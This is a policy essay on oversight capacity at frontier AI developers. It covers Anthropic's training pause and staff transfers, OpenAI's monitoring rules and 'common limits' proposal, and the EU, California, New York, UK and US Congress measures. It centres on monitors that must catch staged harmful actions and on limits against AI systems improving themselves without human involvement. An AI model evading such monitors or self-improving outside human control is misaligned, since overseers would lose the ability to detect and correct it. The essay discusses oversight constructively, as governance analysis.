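Meeting the threshold does bring one firmer requirement: Anthropic must get a full outside review if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. But the chief executive and the officer have usually decided by the time the board receives the report, so the reviewers' findings may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete future outside reviews before the board's own review.

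Anthropic has also promised that by 15 January 2027 it will either publish proposals for how policymakers could control the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided not to. The company can keep this promise without proposing anything, and a proposal to governments would not bind Anthropic itself. A proposal could still be useful if it explained how to tell when development is outpacing oversight, because governments and companies would both need such a measure.

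### Moving staff from capabilities to safety

The pause Dario Amodei announced on 30 November covered training as well as release. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. Most came from the teams that train and run its models. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

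This is the clearest case of a developer adding oversight staff while holding back a capability step. Transferring existing staff to oversight can also be much quicker than hiring. Someone from the pretraining team already knows how the models work and has access to the company's systems, although they may need months to become a good evaluator or security engineer. The transfers may also slow work on new models, which would give overseers more time.

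It is hard to tell how much the transfers strengthened oversight. Some of the staff went into security and safeguards, and may spend little time finding out what models do. A hundred people would also add much more to a group of 200 than to a group of 1,000, so the company should publish the size of each team before and after the move. Better still, it could test the evaluators and monitoring staff on the same set of planted faults before and after the new staff arrived.

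Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January with its progress on safety and security. This amounts to a capacity condition without a stated level, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company resumes because it is ready or because it is impatient. Investors did not obviously object, as the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. However, one morning's share price is little evidence of what a longer delay would cost the company.

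Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. This binding condition on a capability step guarantees overseers time, which they often lack. A well-prepared team can run a substantial set of tests in the ten working days this allows, but can't build new ones if the first results are confusing. The wait also ends after 14 days whatever the overseers have found. The rule would be stronger if the model remained barred from that research until overseers had finished a set list of tests and passed a check of their own detection rate.

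These measures are not yet part of Anthropic's scaling policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the company's voluntary actions first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He also argues that responsible practices spread through recruitment. He asks people who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is his own account of Anthropic's influence, but the mechanism seems plausible for oversight capacity, because evaluators and security researchers are scarce and many would presumably prefer an employer that had promised them enough colleagues and time.

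### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rule is firmer than Anthropic's roadmap goal, because it says a team should not start a covered run without a working monitor. But the rule only requires the monitor to exist and does not set the share of bad behaviour it must catch.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has weaker decision procedures than its September guidelines, which give the head of safety a veto over training runs. The veto would be more useful in the framework, where staff and outsiders would expect it to apply to every model.

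In October, OpenAI said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. This resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped after less than two and a half years without having published a measure of its ability to manage models safely. OpenAI could easily do the same.

The main evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon is METR's 2025 survey, which did not list minimum staffing or skill among the common elements of company policies. Such a survey could miss a clause that only one company has, and it predates the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will copy its weaker commitments but not its Risk Reports and roadmap. Stronger commitments could also spread. If one large developer published a detection rate that its evaluators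 had to reach before each new model, the others would have to explain why they had not done the same.

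## Laws, codes and proposals that would bind developers

A law could hold every developer to the same oversight condition and make that condition harder to drop when it became inconvenient. So far, legislators have mostly required companies to describe their oversight. The European Union goes further and specifies some of the staff and time needed for evaluation. A draft bill in the US Congress would let a regulator set minimum levels of human oversight.

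### Europe's rules for evaluation teams

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

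That chapter requires a signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for managing risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for. The code's examples of suitable backgrounds are a PhD or equivalent research experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, and three years of relevant work. Teams must also get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. For most risks and methods, the code treats 20 business days or more as a sign that the time was sufficient.

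Twenty business days is far longer than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's own evaluators had longer. But the figure is only indicative, so a company that allowed ten days could argue that ten were enough. Like the time allowance, the rules on evaluators' backgrounds specify inputs rather than whether evaluators can find faults. Experienced, certified inspectors often fail EPRI's test, and a team of PhDs could likewise miss most of the faults planted to test it.

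Under the code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its own assessment, such as poor elicitation. A company with a weak evaluation team should therefore leave a wider margin. But the company makes this judgement itself, and a shortage of evaluators doesn't automatically stop it from continuing. The code would contain a capacity condition if it treated a risk judgement as invalid whenever the evaluators had lacked the required skill or time.

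The Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. From August 2026, the Act allows it to demand documents, evaluate models, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also needs companies to tell it when something goes wrong. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents companies must report. A duty to have "appropriate" staff could similarly let a company decide that it has done enough.

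### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier safety framework that covers its internal governance and use of outside assessors. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't set a minimum number of evaluators or a standard for their work.

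SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer promised not to release a model until its evaluators had found 59 of 61 planted faults, then released it after they had found 50, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state can enforce a capacity condition only if a company has voluntarily adopted one, and the company could remove it from its framework as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

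This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. The $1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties. By comparison, the EU's 3% penalty would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Legislating too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step and think California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate AI.

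California has not fully settled how detailed the frameworks should be. It could ask every company for the same few figures, such as the number of evaluators, the number of vacancies and the latest score on planted faults. After a few years, researchers could compare these figures with the problems that outsiders later found in each company's models. That would provide some of the missing evidence on whether larger teams do better, although it would be weak with so few companies.

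The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the amended Act mostly requires disclosure and would not hold back a model just because its developer had too few evaluators.

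### OpenAI's call for common limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed something much closer to a capacity condition for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but left open both the threshold and the way to pass the check.

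Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described the idea in more detail about a week earlier, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Under such a rule, a developer with excellent safeguards would still have to wait if nobody could monitor the next model well enough. None of the companies' current frameworks has a condition like this.

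Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. This is sensible in one respect, because models tend to become harder to monitor as their perplexity falls. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, and expects current auditing methods to get worse at the same time.

Companies can't compare their scores directly, though. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (words or word fragments) than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexity per token lower. Suppose two models predict a 6,000-character passage equally well, so that the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −910 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 910 / 1,300 = 0.70, while a model that splits it into 1,625 gets 0.56 and appears to have passed the limit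 already. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both models 0.15.

Developers would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and make sure that no model had been trained on it. Even then, perplexity could miss gains from reinforcement learning or better tools, so the limits would need other measurements, which Pachocki allows for.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This fairly describes its present effect, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone. But the form of the rule is good, and developers could supply the number. They could agree, for example, that nobody trains past the first limit until monitors catch at least 90% of staged harmful actions by the best existing models, including actions that need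 no written reasoning. If the milestone were only a "successor" to current monitors, a company could install a new tool and declare the condition met.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

Dario Amodei published five principles for AI legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Under these principles, a developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block public release, internal use and frontier training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

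These powers would reach the early capability steps that outsiders rarely see. But they would depend on how dangerous a model appeared, not directly on whether the developer's staff were good enough to judge the danger. Amodei wants a clear administrative process so that officials don't block models arbitrarily. A capacity condition would suit such a process well, because a company can check whether its evaluators found 50 faults or 59. Officials would have to use much more judgement to decide that a risk was unacceptable.

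Two of the principles concern speed. Amodei wants a limit to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, possibly through a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. Amodei also wants the law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

A speed limit gives overseers more time, but it doesn't ensure that they can do their work. Suppose a law stretched the gap between generations of models from four months to eight. A developer that needed nine months to build its evaluation team would still be a month late, and a developer that already had the team would wait four extra months. A capacity condition would hold back the first developer and let the second go ahead. But a speed limit can help even if nobody knows how to measure oversight capacity or no team can test for some danger, so a legislature could reasonably want both.

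The remaining principle would require every frontier developer to host outside evaluators with roughly the access that employees have. Several companies have already promised this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that evaluators start with the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on what those agents can do, and model alignment. It also calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate concerns.

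Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Early evidence supports this concern. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. A legal right of access would help, but if evaluators found an oversight team too small, someone would still need the power to delay the model.

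### Britain's list of practices

AISI takes a voluntary approach. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices and controls it thinks developers most urgently need. Rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, and some risks now arise during a model's development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the document as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation.

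AISI is not trying to make any of this mandatory, so companies can build more capable AI without it. AISI also could not enforce such a rule. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A tester in that position may hesitate to report that a company's own evaluators are poor, because the company could refuse to share its next model.

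The list could still gain some force through technical standards. AISI hopes that best practice will later inform formal standards, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards in their frameworks. If a standard set a minimum detection rate for evaluators, those developers would have to explain how they had taken it into account. They could say they had chosen a different method, but they could not easily ignore the standard.

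### Proposals in Washington

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal from November that names no sponsor or author, would sort AI models by how dangerous they are. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards. The system is based on the US government's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for applying them.

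Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while models are in development. The proposal doesn't explicitly give them the power to stop a training run or a release.

The agencies could turn the hazard scale into a set of capacity conditions by including overseers among the required safeguards. For example, the second-highest level could require a monitor that catches 90% of staged harmful actions, and the highest level could require one that catches 98%. The agencies would have only six months to agree on how to measure loss of control, for which there is no accepted test.

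*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards before internal use or release |
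| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a capacity condition. It would allow CAISI, the federal testing centre, to require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

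The effect would depend on what CAISI specified. It could require a human to approve every major research decision, but this would do little good if approvers had only five minutes for each one. It could instead forbid a company from starting its next training run until its reviewers caught a set share of planted problems. That rule would be a full capacity condition, and the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote seems broad enough to allow it.

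Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days would release about five in that time. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency stop orders, which would cover some of the gap, but using it would depend on someone noticing the emergency. The draft is also far from becoming law. It has one Republican backer, and an academic whom Stanton interviewed expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

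The bills' supporters will also have to decide how much to leave to companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The letter doesn't mention staffing, but a capacity condition that each company wrote for itself would not meet the request for government standards.

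### Whether the government has enough evaluators

A regulator can also have too few overseers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

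If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, they would release nearly 17 models a year. One government team that needed six weeks per model could evaluate fewer than nine a year, so about half the models would come out without a finished evaluation. Two teams could evaluate all 17, but only if the releases were evenly spaced. If three developers finished models in the same week, one would wait six weeks for its evaluation to begin.

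Congress could require developers to wait until CAISI has finished evaluating a model before releasing it. Developers would then have a reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, because its staff shortages would delay their products. But if CAISI were badly underfunded, perhaps deliberately, it could hold up the whole industry. The law could reduce this risk by charging developers fees that cover the evaluations, and by letting a licensed outside team take over when CAISI runs late.

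OpenAI's June proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws before the federal evaluation methods exist, leaving a period with neither state rules nor a working federal system. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of these rules apply to a model once it passes some threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the large companies that build frontier models. The law would cover a company based on characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research and development, with around $1 billion as one possible threshold.

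Training computation is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, because developers also improve models with better methods and by giving them more computing power when they answer. Many risks also come from how a company works as a whole, including its security and its use of unreleased models. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss much of that risk.

Regulating the whole company suits oversight capacity because a company's evaluators and reviewers usually cover several of its models. Suppose a company has ten evaluators and three models in development. Under separate rules for each model, it might count the same ten people three times. A regulator that looked at the whole company would see that each model had, on average, just over three evaluators.

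A rule for the company still needs to account for differences between models. Ten evaluators may be plenty for a small update but far too few for a model that can automate AI research. The simplest arrangement would be to decide which companies the law covers by their spending, then test their overseers before each capability step. SB 53 already uses both company and model triggers, but its company trigger is based on revenue, which would exempt a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything from most of the law's duties. A trigger based on spending would cover that laboratory.

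### Whether waiting gives the lead to less careful rivals

Developers often object that if one company waits alone, a less careful one will take the lead. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause mainly for this reason, and OpenAI makes the same point when it argues for shared rules. The objection is plausible if building an evaluation team takes most of a year.

Suppose a careful developer is ready to train its next model now but needs nine months to build up its oversight. Its rival will be ready to train in four months. If only the careful developer waits, the rival will start training five months before the careful developer. If the law requires both to wait until they have enough oversight, and the rival also needs nine months once it is ready to train, the careful developer keeps its four-month lead.

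But if the rival has already hired most of its evaluators and needs only two more months, it could start after six months, three months ahead of the company that neglected its oversight. Today, a company that hires evaluators pays for something its competitors can skip. Under a shared capacity condition, the same hiring could win it the lead, so the rule would give companies a reason to build up their oversight early.

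Amodei hopes to achieve something similar without a law through a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and others copy them. But Amodei also accepts that leading the field speeds it up, and that one company's "defection" is enough to endanger the public. Both are good reasons to prefer a binding rule.

Some of the support for slowing down may be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one. A rule that delayed everyone equally would help the leader stay ahead. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing developers, also responded favourably, so the idea doesn't appeal only to the leader. But agreeing with an essay commits them to very little, and Karpf's concern is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the minimum oversight capacity.

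A national law also can't bind developers abroad. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, limits on Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, and better protection of model weights and research secrets. These measures could make a delay less damaging, but they don't guarantee any particular amount of time. The EU's AI Act covers any developer, foreign or domestic, that offers its model in the EU, but it would do little about a model that a foreign company or government kept for its own use.

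The objection that a delay would help competitors is convincing against a long wait by one company. It is weaker against a rule for all the leading developers in one country, but strong again if a foreign developer is close behind. It also applies to any safeguard that takes time, but a company can shorten the delay from a capacity condition by hiring, training and testing its overseers in advance.

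### Whether minimums shut out small developers

A large company can afford a fixed number of evaluators much more easily than a small one can. If a law required 20 evaluators at $500,000 a year each, the $10 million total would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and half of revenue for one with $20 million. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's June proposal to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach as it tried to enter the frontier. Whether these checks protect existing companies would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid for them.

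A high threshold would exempt most small companies. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford 20 evaluators, who would take 1% of that budget. A company could still face the full cost all at once when it crossed the threshold. A regulator could phase the cost in, for example by requiring a quarter of the tests at half the threshold.

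Exempting small companies is safe only if their models are not very dangerous. A small developer could cheaply add a dangerous ability to a model whose weights another company has published, so the law would also need a threshold based on what a model can do, even if few small companies ever reached it.

Requiring a detection rate instead of a headcount would help a small but skilled company. Eight excellent evaluators with good software could pass a test that a mediocre team of 30 would fail. The company could also hire an outside team for a few weeks instead of employing one all year. Khan suggests that, with so few frontier developers, the government could carry out the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry. If it charged by company size, a start-up would pay less than its largest competitor for the same test.

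Even a required detection rate could make it harder for small companies to hire. If the largest developers each needed 50 more good evaluators to pass, they would offer higher salaries and recruit from the same small pool as everyone else, including government. Public money for training evaluators would help small developers more than an exemption would, because it would increase the supply of evaluators.
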